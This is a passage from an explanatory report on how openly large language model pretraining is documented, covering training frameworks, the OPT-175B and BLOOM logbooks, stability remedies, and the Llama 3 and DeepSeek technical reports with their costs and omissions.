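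Other organisations turned more of this knowledge into code. Microsoft put ZeRO into its DeepSpeed library in 2020. PyTorch's developers later wrote TorchTitan, which combines the main methods in a form that users can modify. Google published MaxText, which is written in its own JAX software and runs on both Nvidia's chips and Google's TPUs. In February 2025 DeepSeek, a company close to the frontier, released some of the code behind its large models, including DeepEP for moving tokens between experts and DualPipe for scheduling pipeline stages. Others soon built on this code. Ai2's framework, for instance, can use the second version of DeepEP when a layer's experts are spread over several servers.

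Companies outside the traditional AI laboratories publish such code too. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, released the program it uses to train its own mixture-of-experts models on Nvidia's 72-chip racks. Sul, Brown and colleagues write in *Mixture-of-Kittens* that the expert layers can take more than half the total training time.

Ai2 released Olmo-core 3 on 1 October 2026. *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) presents it as an efficient way to train mixture-of-experts models in the trillion-parameter range, at a time when compute costs keep out many academic researchers and smaller laboratories. Tao and colleagues tested five models, from 12.9 billion parameters on 16 chips to 1.2 trillion on 512, and measured a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of 34 to 40 percent. These tests assigned tokens to experts at random, which spreads the load more evenly than a real router would, so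 actual training would probably be slower. The team also ran a model with 2.38 trillion parameters, but only for nine steps.

Their report is unusually open about what failed. They tried several ways of transferring data while the chips were calculating, and found that doing both at once can slow the calculations by more time than it saves. In one test on two servers, it slowed the experts' calculations by 23 to 27 percent.

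The following table gives some measured speeds. The two marked "about" come from applying the simple formula to the published tokens per second.

| Model | Framework | Chips | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, all active | OLMo-core before version 3 | Nvidia H100 | About 42% |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion, all active | MaxText | Google TPU | Up to 57.4% |
| EUROPA's test model, 952 billion, 33 billion active | TorchTitan | 384 Nvidia GH200 | About 26% |
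| 1.2 trillion, 58 billion active | Olmo-core 3 | 512 Nvidia B300 | 38.1% |
| Marin, 535 billion, 23 billion active | Open Athena's own | Nvidia GB200 racks | 21.5% |

The MaxText result comes from Google's rerun of Olmo 3, described in *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026). The TorchTitan figure is probably too low, because the texts were 65,536 tokens long and the formula leaves out much of the attention computation that texts that long require.

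Code shows what a team did but often not why, and free teaching texts explain some of the reasons. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, published in 2025 by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, explains the parallelism methods and tests them in thousands of experiments. The company's *Smol Training Playbook*, from the same year, recounts the training of a 3-billion-parameter model, including a restart after about a trillion tokens because the team found that chips sharing the work by tensor parallelism were all starting from the same random seed. *How To Scale Your Model*, written by Google researchers, teaches readers to estimate on paper whether calculation or communication will limit a given layout. Practitioners refer to it; Wojdyla, for example, sends readers there for the point at which moving tokens takes less communication than moving parameters.

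### How Open Athena arrived at its own code

Open Athena reached that point with Marin. Its engineers first planned a 360-billion-parameter model, the largest they could fit on one rack, where they could count on 64 chips. They intended to train it with FSDP alone. The experts held about 97 percent of the parameters, so nearly all the data FSDP gathered would have been expert weights, most of which any one token would not use.

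Wojdyla's figures for the larger model show why the team changed the plan. In one example, each rack processes 1,024 texts of 4,096 tokens, or about 65,500 tokens per chip. To send each token to 8 experts as 3,072 two-byte numbers, a chip transmits about 3.2 gigabytes per layer, and it receives the same amount back in results. If the experts hold about 97 percent of this model's parameters too, those in just one of its 48 layers take up roughly 22 gigabytes, all of which FSDP would have to gather on every chip. Expert parallelism therefore moves less than a third as much data, partly because the model compresses each token from 6,144 numbers to 3,072 before sending it. It also saves the memory that the gathered experts would have occupied, so the team could increase the model from 360 to 535 billion parameters while keeping the active number at about 23 billion.

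Expert parallelism can be implemented in many ways, however, and the existing code did not show the engineers which to use. They tried FSDP, then off-the-shelf kernels (small programs that run directly on the chip), and finally wrote their own. According to Wojdyla, each option traded off speed, model size and the number of dropped tokens differently. Their kernel reserves a fixed amount of space for the tokens going to each expert. This simplifies the exchange between chips, but tokens that arrive when the space is full are not processed by that expert.

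With this kernel, the run reached an MFU of 21.5 percent and dropped 3.4 percent of token-to-expert assignments. A token that loses an assignment still passes through its other experts and the rest of the layer, which limits the effect of the drops. Dial's chart of the run shows a later switch to a "ragged" exchange, in which the chips can send each other unequal amounts of data.

An MFU of 21.5 percent is well below what Ai2 measured in its tests, but it isn't necessarily a sign of poor engineering. Meta (2026) reports 20 to 25 percent for a large model that recommends content and adverts, after doubling its efficiency, although such models work differently from language models. Marin's team also had limited time, with 768 chips available from mid-July and the goal of training the best possible model by December. Dial writes that the engineers asked themselves every week whether another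 week of tuning would produce a better model than launching immediately. They launched in August, several weeks before Olmo-core 3 came out, and in any case Olmo-core is built on PyTorch while Marin uses JAX.

### What the frameworks leave out

The largest gap in public training code is tuning for new hardware. The EUROPA consortium of the company Domyn and two German Fraunhofer research institutes used TorchTitan on JUPITER, a European public supercomputer. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) reports that the consortium's model at first processed 90 tokens per second on each chip, and about 1,300 after tuning. On the 384 chips in the test, a trillion tokens would have taken about 11 months at the first speed and 23 days at the second.

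JUPITER was built for general scientific research, and its links between servers are 36 times slower than the link between each GPU and its CPU. The engineers rearranged the optimizer's data to avoid most of its communication, moved some activations into CPU memory, and changed when FSDP gathers parameters, which freed about 14 GiB on each GPU.

Nvidia's engineers found a similar gap on their own hardware. When Lee, Berchtold and colleagues (2026, summarised on the Korean PyTorch forum) trained DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, on GB200 chips without optimisation, each chip performed 103 trillion operations per second. Communication took up 84 percent of the total running time of the chips' programs. After they tuned the software, each chip performed 1,068 trillion operations per second.

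These comparisons probably exaggerate how much rare skill is needed, since a competent team would not accept the starting speed and some of the improvements may have been easy. EUROPA's engineers were also not from a frontier company. They contributed improvements to TorchTitan and PyTorch, so the next user of a similar machine will have less to do, which fits the economists' account of tacit knowledge. But they could share these improvements only after finding them, and a frontier company that is always among the first to use new chips keeps its lead in the meantime.

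Advice based on one machine can also be wrong for another. Moving activations to CPU memory helped on JUPITER, where each GPU has a very fast link to its CPU. Tao and colleagues tried this on their B300 servers but gave it up because the CPU-GPU link was too slow. They also warn against comparing their results with those from 72-GPU racks, because their servers' fast links connect only eight GPUs.

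Some published code runs only on certain networks. DeepEP, DeepSeek's code for expert parallelism, relies on GPUs sending commands directly to the network hardware. Finn (2026) explains in *UCCL-EP* that the network of Isambard-AI, the United Kingdom's national AI supercomputer, doesn't allow this. Finn's company wanted to use the code for running models rather than training them. The UCCL project has rewritten DeepEP's methods for other networks, but as of June 2026 it did not support Isambard-AI's network either.

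Users still choose the layout largely by hand. They set how many chips to assign to each kind of parallelism, and the framework applies those settings even if the result is slow. Olmo-core assigns chips to groups in the order the launch software lists them, without checking how they are connected. If someone reorders the list of servers, chips that exchange data constantly may end up on slow links. The run then slows down without failing, and a newcomer who has never seen it at full speed may not notice.

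Errors in the results can be just as hard to see. Tao and colleagues had a bug in which a later microbatch could overwrite data that an earlier one still needed. The loss could still look normal, because the corrupted values were often ordinary numbers. Marin's engineers found that in about one run in ten, at roughly one step in 10,000, the size of the parameters in the final layer collapsed because the software had divided a calculation incorrectly among several chips. Dial says the team found such problems by using the hardware as much as possible in the month before launch and looking at many graphs without knowing what to expect. Both teams fixed their bugs in public code, so later users won't have to rediscover them, but a team that rewrites the code for a different machine may introduce new ones. Nous Research, whose engineers train with a heavily modified version of TorchTitan, remarks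 in *Field Notes on Scaling MoE Expert Parallelism with DeepEP* that debugging sessions and "2 AM fixes don't usually make it into polished papers".

Frameworks also depend on people to keep the cluster working. Chips fail so often that Open Athena counted on only 64 of the 72 in each rack. A framework can save the state of a run and resume it later, and Olmo-core can even resume with a different layout. But people still have to find the faulty chip or cable, replace it, and decide whether to go on without it in the meantime. They also need software to assign jobs to machines and prepare the data. Marin's team, which Hall says grew from one full-time employee to ten in a year, wrote its own systems for both. Those systems are public too, but they do not include the experience of running a cluster through months of breakdowns. The best public records of that experience are the logs a few teams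 kept during training.

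## OPT-175B and BLOOM: what public training logs revealed

In May 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, a language model the same size as OpenAI's GPT-3, along with a 114-page logbook its engineers kept during training. At the time BigScience, a collaboration of hundreds of researchers, was training the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM and posting its logs on the web every hour. Both models are now far behind the frontier, but few developers have since published as much about what went wrong in a large training run.

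### Sixty-three days at Meta

Meta gave five engineers about 1,000 Nvidia A100 chips for three months to train OPT-175B. They calculated that training on 300 billion tokens would take 33 days if nothing broke. *Has It Trained Yet?* (Teague, 2022) contains notes on a talk by Susan Zhang, one of the five, who described about ten false starts in the first month. A bug in the tensor-parallelism code made some of these runs useless. The training text also contained stray escape characters, and the model lowered its loss by learning to predict them.

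Full-scale training ran from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that hardware failures on the 992 chips led to at least 35 manual restarts and the replacement of more than 100 servers, and estimates that there were also more than 70 automatic restarts. For a manual restart, an engineer paused the run, tested the servers, removed the faulty ones and resumed from the last checkpoint. The cloud provider once accidentally deleted the whole cluster while adding spare machines. Idle servers cost $2,500 an hour, according to a line of the log quoted in the course notes *Infrastructure and platforms for training*.

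Lockwood, in *OPT-175B*, estimates that the cluster did useful work only 52 to 59 percent of the time. The true share was probably higher, because he assumes the chips always ran at 147 trillion operations per second, which Zhang and colleagues give as the upper limit. Slides by Bauer, Bode and colleagues, also based on the logbook, put the time lost to errors at 18 of 54 days.

### Three decisions from the log

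The engineers started the first full-scale attempt, run 11, with settings they had chosen themselves. Their learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was five times GPT-3's. The run became unstable within a few hundred updates. They cut the learning rate to a quarter of its initial value, put tighter limits on the gradients and tried skipping batches that produced large ones. They also replaced a function whose formula contains a cube, in case it was producing numbers too large for their 16-bit format. After ten restarts the run kept going, but they couldn't tell whether the model was learning anything.

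They still needed 33 days of training and wanted to finish and test the model before the end of the year. In mid-November they abandoned run 11 and started run 12, copying the settings of GPT-3 and Nvidia's Megatron code as closely as they could. They had no proof that these settings would work on their cluster, only some evidence that other teams had used them successfully on large models.

Run 12 became unstable too, and the team considered replacing its optimizer, Adam, with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), an older and simpler method. To avoid stopping to write new code, the engineers tried to imitate SGD by changing Adam's settings. They discovered six restarts later that one of the settings had never taken effect, so the results were invalid. They then tried real SGD once, saw no improvement and went back to Adam. Zhang later said that the learning rate had probably been too low,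 and that a bug had disabled weight decay, which slightly shrinks the parameters at every update.

The paper covers this episode in one parenthesis: "optimization plateaued quickly, and we reverted back to AdamW". The team had hardly tested SGD, but someone who read only the paper could reasonably conclude that it doesn't work for a model this large. This is good evidence that a record of the work can convey something the paper doesn't, though two more sentences in the paper would have been enough to include it.

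For the rest of the run, the engineers mostly handled trouble by returning to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate. They cut it from 9 to 6, 5.4 and then 4 (in units of 10⁻⁵), raised it to 6 again, and then cut it to 4.5 and 3. They also had to guess which checkpoint to return to. Very small gradients round to zero in the 16-bit format they used, so the software multiplied the loss by a scale factor before computing gradients, and reduced the factor when the numbers became too large. Zhang and colleagues noticed that when the loss diverged, this factor tended to fall sharply towards zero while the activations in the last layer rose sharply. They therefore chose checkpoints where the factor was still at least 1 and after which the activations shrank, though they did not know what caused the correlation. Teague writes that the team mostly made such decisions by debate, without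 a formal process for experiments.

### BLOOM's rehearsal

BigScience ran into many of its problems before the main run, while training a 104-billion-parameter model that it had made unusually wide "to learn how to deal with training instabilities". *Understanding Training Loss Patterns* includes graphs from this period in which training progresses a little after each restart and then diverges. Halving the learning rate helped until the loss spiked at update 11,500 and took about 2,000 updates to recover. The team had more success with smaller starting values for the parameters. It also added a normalisation step after the embedding layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers.

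The main run began on 11 March 2022 on the French public supercomputer Jean Zay. The run had 416 A100s (BigScience, 2022), with 384 in use at a time and the others kept as spares. *BLOOM* (BigScience Workshop, 2024) reports that one or two chips failed per week and that the loss spiked once, after which the model quickly recovered.

The rehearsal helped, but BigScience had also changed the number format. The 104-billion-parameter trial used the same 16-bit format as OPT, FP16, which cannot represent numbers above 65,504. BLOOM used bfloat16, a 16-bit format that is less precise but covers about the same range as 32-bit numbers. BigScience Workshop acknowledges that the new format might have made the extra normalisation step unnecessary, and that this step made the model somewhat worse at unfamiliar tasks. So anyone who copied the step from the chronicle may have weakened their model unnecessarily.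 Meta's team could have used bfloat16 too, and Teague's notes describe its failure to do so as an oversight.

### What makes a run unstable

Adam divides each parameter's average gradient by a measure of how large its gradients have recently been:

update = learning rate × m / (√v + ε)

Here m is Adam's running average of recent gradients, v is its running average of their squares, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The setting β₂ determines how many recent updates v covers, roughly 1/(1 − β₂). If the gradients suddenly grow, v takes time to catch up, and the updates are too large until it does. These large updates can damage the model, which makes the next gradients even larger. Both teams lowered β₂ to 0.95, so v covered about 20 updates. At 0.999, the value BigScience had used before, v covers about 1,000.

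Gradient clipping limits the damage from any one batch. The software measures the overall size of the gradient, ‖g‖, and shrinks the gradient if this exceeds a limit c:

g ← g × min(1, c / ‖g‖)

Thomas (2026), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32b*, uses a one-parameter model to explain why large gradients are dangerous. In plain gradient descent, each step is the slope times the learning rate, so one very steep spot can move the parameter a long way. Gradient clipping reduces this risk by limiting the gradient's size. If the limit is 1 and the gradient's size is 10, the software divides every component by 10, which preserves the direction. Meta's team lowered its limit from 2.5 to 0.3 over runs 11 and 12.

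A lower learning rate makes every training step smaller, including the harmful ones. The model also learns more slowly, so a team that sets the rate too low wastes computing power.

When Google's engineers trained PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, in 2022, its loss spiked about 20 times even though they clipped gradients. Each time, they went back about 100 updates and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches, and the spike did not return. When the engineers trained on the same batches from a different checkpoint, the loss didn't spike, so they concluded that a spike requires both particular data and a particular state of the model. The choice of data can still matter. Zhang and colleagues left out parts of the Pile, a public collection of text, partly because some of those parts caused sudden jumps in the gradients of a small test model.

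Other remedies stop numbers inside the model from growing too large. In attention, the model gives each earlier token a score by multiplying two lists of d numbers, a query q and a key k:

score = q · k / √d

It then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. If the queries and keys grow during training, one score can dominate the others, so that its weight is almost 1 and the rest are almost 0. Small changes in the parameters can then have abrupt effects. QK-Norm, which Instella uses, rescales every query and key to a standard length before the multiplication. Apart from a learned adjustment, this prevents any score from exceeding √d, which is about 11 when d is 128.

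The model's final outputs can drift in a similar way. The model gives every possible next token a score z and turns the scores into probabilities by dividing each exp(z) by their sum, Z. Adding 50 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the ordinary loss does nothing to keep the scores small, and large scores make low-precision arithmetic inaccurate. The z-loss adds a small penalty, which for PaLM was

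10⁻⁴ × (log Z)²

This pulls log Z towards zero and keeps the scores within a reasonable range.

Initialisation, the choice of random starting values, also affects stability. In a layer of width h, each output is a sum of h products, so its typical size grows with √h. For the 104-billion-parameter model, BigScience cancelled this growth by drawing the starting values from a bell curve with standard deviation √(2 / (5h)), or about 0.006 at the model's width of 11,600. Good starting values don't guarantee stability later in training. Ai2's *Investigating pretraining dynamics and stability with OLMo checkpoints* describes an unstable 7-billion-parameter run in which researchers suspected that shrinking embeddings were part of the problem.

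The Chinese company Moonshot AI had to find another way to control attention scores for Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters that it released in 2025. It wanted to use the Muon optimizer, but in a smaller test with Muon the scores rose above 1,000. QK-Norm did not suit K2's design, which saves memory by storing keys in compressed form. Moonshot's engineers instead checked the largest score in each attention head after every update. If it exceeded 100, they shrank the parameters that produce the queries and keys. In the simplest case, the software multiplies both sets by

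√(100 / largest score)

If the largest score is 400, for instance, it halves both, and the score drops to 100. Moonshot calls this method QK-Clip. It became unnecessary after about 30 percent of K2's training, because the scores had settled below the limit on their own.

### From emergency measures to defaults

Engineers now build most of these remedies into a run before it starts.

| Problem | What teams did in 2021 and 2022 | Common practice since |
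|---|---|---|
| Large gradients | OPT's engineers lowered the clipping limit during training | A fixed limit, usually 1 |
| Numbers outside the 16-bit range | OPT's engineers restarted where the scale factor looked healthy | bfloat16 from the start |
| Bad combinations of batch and model | PaLM's engineers went back and skipped batches by hand | Some software skips an update if the gradient is abnormally large |
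| Large attention scores | OPT and BLOOM had no specific limit | QK-Norm or QK-Clip |
| Drifting output scores | PaLM used the z-loss | Several developers use it, including Ai2 for OLMo 2 |

Recovery from hardware failures has become more automatic as well. Meta (2024) describes software that detects faults and restarts training quickly.

Developers now report much more stable training runs. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, about 50 times as many as OPT-175B processed, without a loss spike. DeepSeek reported no irrecoverable spikes for DeepSeek-V3 in 2024, and in 2026 the American company Arcee AI reported no spikes at all for Trinity Large, a 400-billion-parameter model trained on 17 trillion tokens. These reports probably make training look easier than it is, because a developer whose run fails usually has no model to write a report about. Teams that work in public still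 have trouble. The nonprofit LLM360 had two major spikes while training its 65-billion-parameter K2, which is unrelated to Kimi K2, and published the damaged checkpoints in *K2 Spike 2* for others to study. Marin had a spike while training a 32-billion-parameter model, and the loss never fully recovered.

### How much later teams learned from the logs

Meta hoped that the logbook would help newcomers, and it did. Leaders of Ai2's OLMo project told the newsletter Interconnects that they "knew nothing" when they started in early 2023. They found hundreds of pages in the OPT and BLOOM logs on "whatever can go wrong during pre-training". The 2022 paper on GLM-130B, a Chinese and English model from Tsinghua University, discusses both teams' remedies, but its developers chose a different one, reducing the gradients of the embedding layer. *ML Engineering* (2024), a practical handbook, lists public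 logbooks among the best sources on training instabilities.

Most of the newer defaults came from other work, though. Google's researchers had used bfloat16 and the z-loss before the logs came out. QK-Norm dates from a 2020 paper on translation, and became better known after Google used it to stabilise a large vision model in 2023. Researchers could test such ideas on small models, which develop some of the same instabilities if the learning rate is high enough. The logs could not replace these tests, because Meta's engineers often changed several things at once. Readers can see what the engineers did before a run recovered, but not which change fixed it.

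Ai2's experience shows the limits of learning from logs. In early 2024, about a year after its team studied the logs, a 70-billion-parameter OLMo run stalled at around 1.3 trillion tokens. The loss kept spiking, and the run diverged once the size of the gradient reached 0.4, whatever the engineers changed. They found milder versions of both symptoms in their 7-billion-parameter model, where a test took about 12 hours. They then compared their setup with that of Amber, a stable model whose data and code LLM360 had published, and changed one or two things at a time. They also took ideas from a paper on loss spikes and from regular conversations with the Meta team behind Chameleon.

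The most important change was to the initialisation. Ai2 had used a more elaborate scheme because it did better in tests of 100 to 200 billion tokens, but the scheme's weakness appeared only much later in training. The team could hardly have learned of this from the 2022 logs, since OPT processed only 300 billion tokens and BLOOM about 366 billion. The replacement was a default setting in Nvidia's Megatron code, which had been public since 2019.

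## Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3: detailed reports without the data

Few developers have kept public logs since OPT-175B and BLOOM, but several have published long technical reports after training. Two of the most detailed describe Llama 3 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, and DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek released that December. Both models came close to the best closed models of the time on benchmarks. A capable engineer can learn a lot from the reports about running a large training job, but very little about what text to train on.

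### How Meta sized and ran Llama 3 405B

Meta's team had a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, some 500 times Instella's main run, and had to decide how to divide it between a larger model and more text. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how they used small models to decide. They fixed a compute budget, trained models of several sizes within it, and plotted each model's loss against the number of tokens it had processed. A model that is too large for the budget gets too little text, and one that is too small cannot make full use of the text it gets. The losses therefore form a U-shaped curve, with the best compromise at the bottom. The team repeated this for budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP, using models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula to the lowest points:

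best number of tokens = A × C^α

Here C is the budget in FLOP, A is 0.29 and α is 0.53. From this fit, the team estimated 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens for the full budget. Meta chose 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens.

A reader who puts the published constants into the formula gets about 10.5 trillion tokens instead, and therefore a model of about 600 billion parameters. Rounding probably explains most of the gap, since raising α from 0.53 to 0.538 closes it. The error might not matter much, because Meta's team found that the curve is fairly flat around its lowest point at large budgets. Meta also fitted the formula to its own data, so a team with different text should repeat the small runs anyway.

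The small runs also helped Meta predict benchmark scores. The team first estimated how the probability a model assigns to correct answers rises with compute, then how accuracy rises with that probability. For ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the prediction was only slightly too low, despite extrapolating to almost 4,000 times the compute of the largest of these runs.

Meta trained the model on up to 16,384 H100s, using tensor, pipeline, context and fully sharded data parallelism. Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) was 43 percent on 8,192 chips, 41 percent on 16,384, and 38 percent when training on very long texts. At the speed Meta gives for 16,384 chips, the whole run would take about 67 days if it never stopped.

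There were many breaks. During one 54-day period, training stopped 466 times. Only 47 of the stops were planned, for instance to update firmware. The other 419 came about once every three hours:

| Cause of unexpected stop | Number |
|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 |
| GPU memory | 72 |
| Other GPU faults | 48 |
| Software bugs | 54 |
| Network switches and cables | 35 |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 |
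| Everything else | 30 |

By these counts, GPUs caused 64 percent of the unexpected stops. Meta reports 58.7 percent, but its percentage for faulty GPUs doesn't match the count it gives.

Even so, the cluster spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training, and engineers had to intervene substantially only three times. Meta's OPT-175B team had restarted its run by hand at least 35 times in two months, with about a sixteenth as many chips. The improvement came from software that found faults and restarted the job automatically. This software relied on Meta's own job scheduler, file system and modified version of Nvidia's communication library. Outsiders can learn from the report what such a system has to do, but they still need an equivalent.

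### How DeepSeek used fewer chips

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the simple formula, this took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of the compute for Llama 3 405B. In DeepSeek's own tests, its base model still beat Meta's on most benchmarks. The company used 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Much of the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains how its engineers used these chips efficiently.

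DeepSeek's engineers did most of the multiplications with 8-bit numbers (FP8) instead of the usual 16-bit ones. This doubles the chips' theoretical speed and saves memory, but an 8-bit number can have at most 256 values. Before converting a group of numbers, the software scales them all by the same factor so that the largest fits. If the group is big, a single outlier forces the software to shrink all the other numbers, and many may round to zero. The engineers used a separate factor for every 128 activations and every 128-by-128 block of parameters, so that an outlier affected only its own small group.

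DeepSeek's engineers also found that when an H800 chip adds up the products of 8-bit (FP8) numbers, it keeps only about 14 bits of the running total. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached almost 2 percent. The engineers fixed this by moving the subtotal to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. They also kept sensitive parts of the model, such as attention and the router, in higher precision. In trials on two smaller models trained on about a trillion tokens, the loss stayed within 0.25 percent of the loss with 16-bit training. Some FP8 software used the imprecise totals by default, so another team could easily have had this problem without knowing why, but a written report was enough to pass on what the engineers had learned.

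DeepSeek also changed how it balanced the load among experts. The usual penalty for uneven loads, called an auxiliary loss, can make the model worse if it is strong, because training then partly serves even loads instead of good predictions. DeepSeek's router gives each expert i a score sᵢ for every token. The engineers added an adjustable bias bᵢ, and the software chose the eight experts with the highest values of

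sᵢ + bᵢ

After every update, DeepSeek lowered the bias of overloaded experts by 0.001 and raised the bias of underloaded ones by the same amount. Suppose a token gives an overloaded expert a score of 0.50 and an underloaded one 0.49. If their biases start equal, the second expert overtakes the first after six updates. The bias affects only which experts are chosen, and the weight of each chosen expert's output still depends on its original score. DeepSeek did not have to drop any tokens, whereas Marin's early setup dropped 3.4 percent of assignments.

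DeepSeek calls the method "auxiliary-loss-free", although it kept a tiny penalty against extreme imbalance within a single text. In a test with a 229-billion-parameter model, the method raised the score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 40.2 to 46.3 but lowered the MMLU score from 68.3 to 67.2. DeepSeek also published a comparison that lets readers infer why the method helps. With 1-billion-parameter models, the usual penalty, which applies to each text separately, gave a loss of 2.258, while the new method and a penalty applied only to the batch as a whole both gave 2.253. The benefit therefore seems to come from letting individual texts use experts unevenly, and a team could get it by using the batch-wide penalty instead of DeepSeek's method.

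The slow links between servers were another obstacle. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers, and exchanging tokens among them took about as long as the calculations. Its engineers wrote a pipeline schedule, DualPipe, that pairs one microbatch's forward pass with another's backward pass. While a chip calculates for one, it transfers data for the other. To make this work, they sent each token to at most four servers and reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication. Ai2's engineers later found that overlapping calculation and communication could take more time than it saved, so the technique may not help on another cluster.

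DualPipe also feeds microbatches into the pipeline from both ends, which requires two copies of the parameters. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) reports that later researchers found this two-ended feeding unnecessary. DeepSeek's description and released code had given outsiders enough information to simplify the method.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek calculated the cost of training by multiplying chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour:

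| Stage | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek-V3's pre-training figure is plausible. It implies 54 days on 2,048 chips, with each chip doing about 343 trillion useful operations a second. That is about 35 percent of an H800's 16-bit peak, or 17 percent of its 8-bit peak. At Meta's reported speed, Llama 3 405B needed about 26 million chip-hours, which would cost about $53 million at the same hourly price.

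The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data" from its training cost, but it describes some of that work. DeepSeek trained eight models to test load balancing and a method of predicting an extra token ahead. At six FLOP per active parameter per token, these eight took about 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 11 percent as much as the main run. That total leaves out the FP8 trials and every experiment that DeepSeek didn't publish.

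The $5.6 million total also leaves out salaries, the cost of obtaining data, and the development of DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model whose answers DeepSeek used in post-training. It is therefore a reasonable estimate of what DeepSeek would have paid to rent GPUs if it had repeated the run with the same data, code and staff. An outsider without these would probably pay considerably more.

### What the reports leave out

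Both reports are strong on engineering and weak on nearly everything else an outsider would need:

| Material | Llama 3 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Shares of four broad categories, no list of sources | Total tokens and general aims |
| Code | No full training program | No full training program, but some important parts |
| Settings | Most of the main ones | Nearly complete |
| Infrastructure | Detailed, including breakdowns | Detailed, including hardware flaws |
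| Stability measures | Few loss spikes, none needing intervention | No irrecoverable spikes or rollbacks |
| Failed experiments | A few remarks | A few remarks |
| Post-training material | Methods and statistics, not the data | Methods, not the data |

Meta's researchers write that they used "a variety of data sources containing knowledge until the end of 2023". About 50 percent of the tokens were general knowledge, 25 percent mathematics and reasoning, 17 percent code and 8 percent text in other languages. During training they added more mathematics, non-English text and recent web pages, and cut back on data they had come to consider low-quality, but they don't say by how much. In a shorter account, DeepSeek's researchers report a larger share of mathematics and code than in their previous model's data, more languages and less repetition, and call the result "14.8T high-quality and diverse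 tokens".

Meta's team chose its data mix by training several small models on each candidate, predicting how a large model would do, and then testing the best candidate on a larger model. An outsider has to repeat this search or start from a public mix, as AMD did with Instella. Outsiders can still train a model without the original data, but the model will probably be worse or the work more expensive.

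Meta says more about its filters. Its team wrote a description of good text, had Llama 2 judge web pages against it, and trained a smaller, faster model to imitate the judgements. Anyone can download Llama 2, so an outsider could build a similar filter. But the report does not include the description or the smaller model, so the outsider couldn't check whether the two filters kept the same pages. The team also deleted any line that appeared more than six times in a group of 30 million documents, which removed some good text but improved the results.

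Neither developer says how many attempts came before the final run, the sort of figure that Collins wanted physicists to publish. One of Meta's few negative results shows how useful such information can be. When the team added GSM8K's training problems at the end of pre-training, an 8-billion-parameter model's score on similar problems rose by 24 percent, but the 405-billion-parameter model hardly improved. A team that ran only the small test would have greatly overestimated the benefit for the larger model.

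DeepSeek published ablations for load balancing, FP8 and multi-token prediction, but none for its choice of data. The report gives most settings, such as a learning rate of 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ and 256 experts per layer, without the alternatives the team rejected. Someone building the same model can copy these settings, but someone building a model of a different size has to guess which ones to change and by how much.

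Both reports list their contributors, but the lists don't show how many person-years of work each model took or which skills were hardest to find. Without this information or the total research budget, a government or new company could not easily estimate what a comparable project requires.

### Why companies keep their data private

Neither company says why it leaves out details when it describes its pre-training data, so outsiders have to infer the reasons. Copyright is an obvious one, because a list of sources would help authors and publishers find their work in the data and sue. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* mentions that Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion, about 270 times what DeepSeek says it spent on training V3.

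California and the European Union now require developers to publish summaries of their training data. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, explains that one purpose of these requirements is to let copyright holders check whether developers have respected their interests, but argues that the practices and reasoning behind the data sets remain hidden. Someone trying to rebuild a data set would most want to know those practices and reasoning.

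Competition is probably an equally important reason for withholding the data. Meta kept Llama 3's architecture close to that of Llama 2, and its researchers attribute the better results mainly to better data and a larger training run. They described the architecture in full but withheld the data. A rival could copy a good data mix at once, whereas advice on running 16,000 chips is useful only to the few organisations that have them.

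These reasons don't apply equally to every company. IBM scored 95 out of 100 in the index, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Companies that mainly sell to businesses were generally more open, perhaps because their customers want to know what went into a model before relying on it.

### DeepSeek-V4 and the reports of 2026

DeepSeek's next major report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), covers a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, which comes to about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or three times the compute for V3. The company judged itself three to six months behind the best closed models on reasoning tests.

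DeepSeek's engineers describe training problems more openly than they did with V3. The loss spiked repeatedly, and going back to an earlier checkpoint helped only until the next spike. They traced the spikes to extreme values in the expert layers, and describe two remedies along with the exact limits they used. They admit they don't fully understand why the remedies work. They also give the layer sizes, learning rates and batch sizes, and have released the code that overlaps communication with the experts' calculations.

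DeepSeek disclosed less about its training resources for V4 than for V3. The introduction to the V3 report gives the number of chips, the hours and the cost, but the V4 report includes none of these in its introduction or its account of pre-training.

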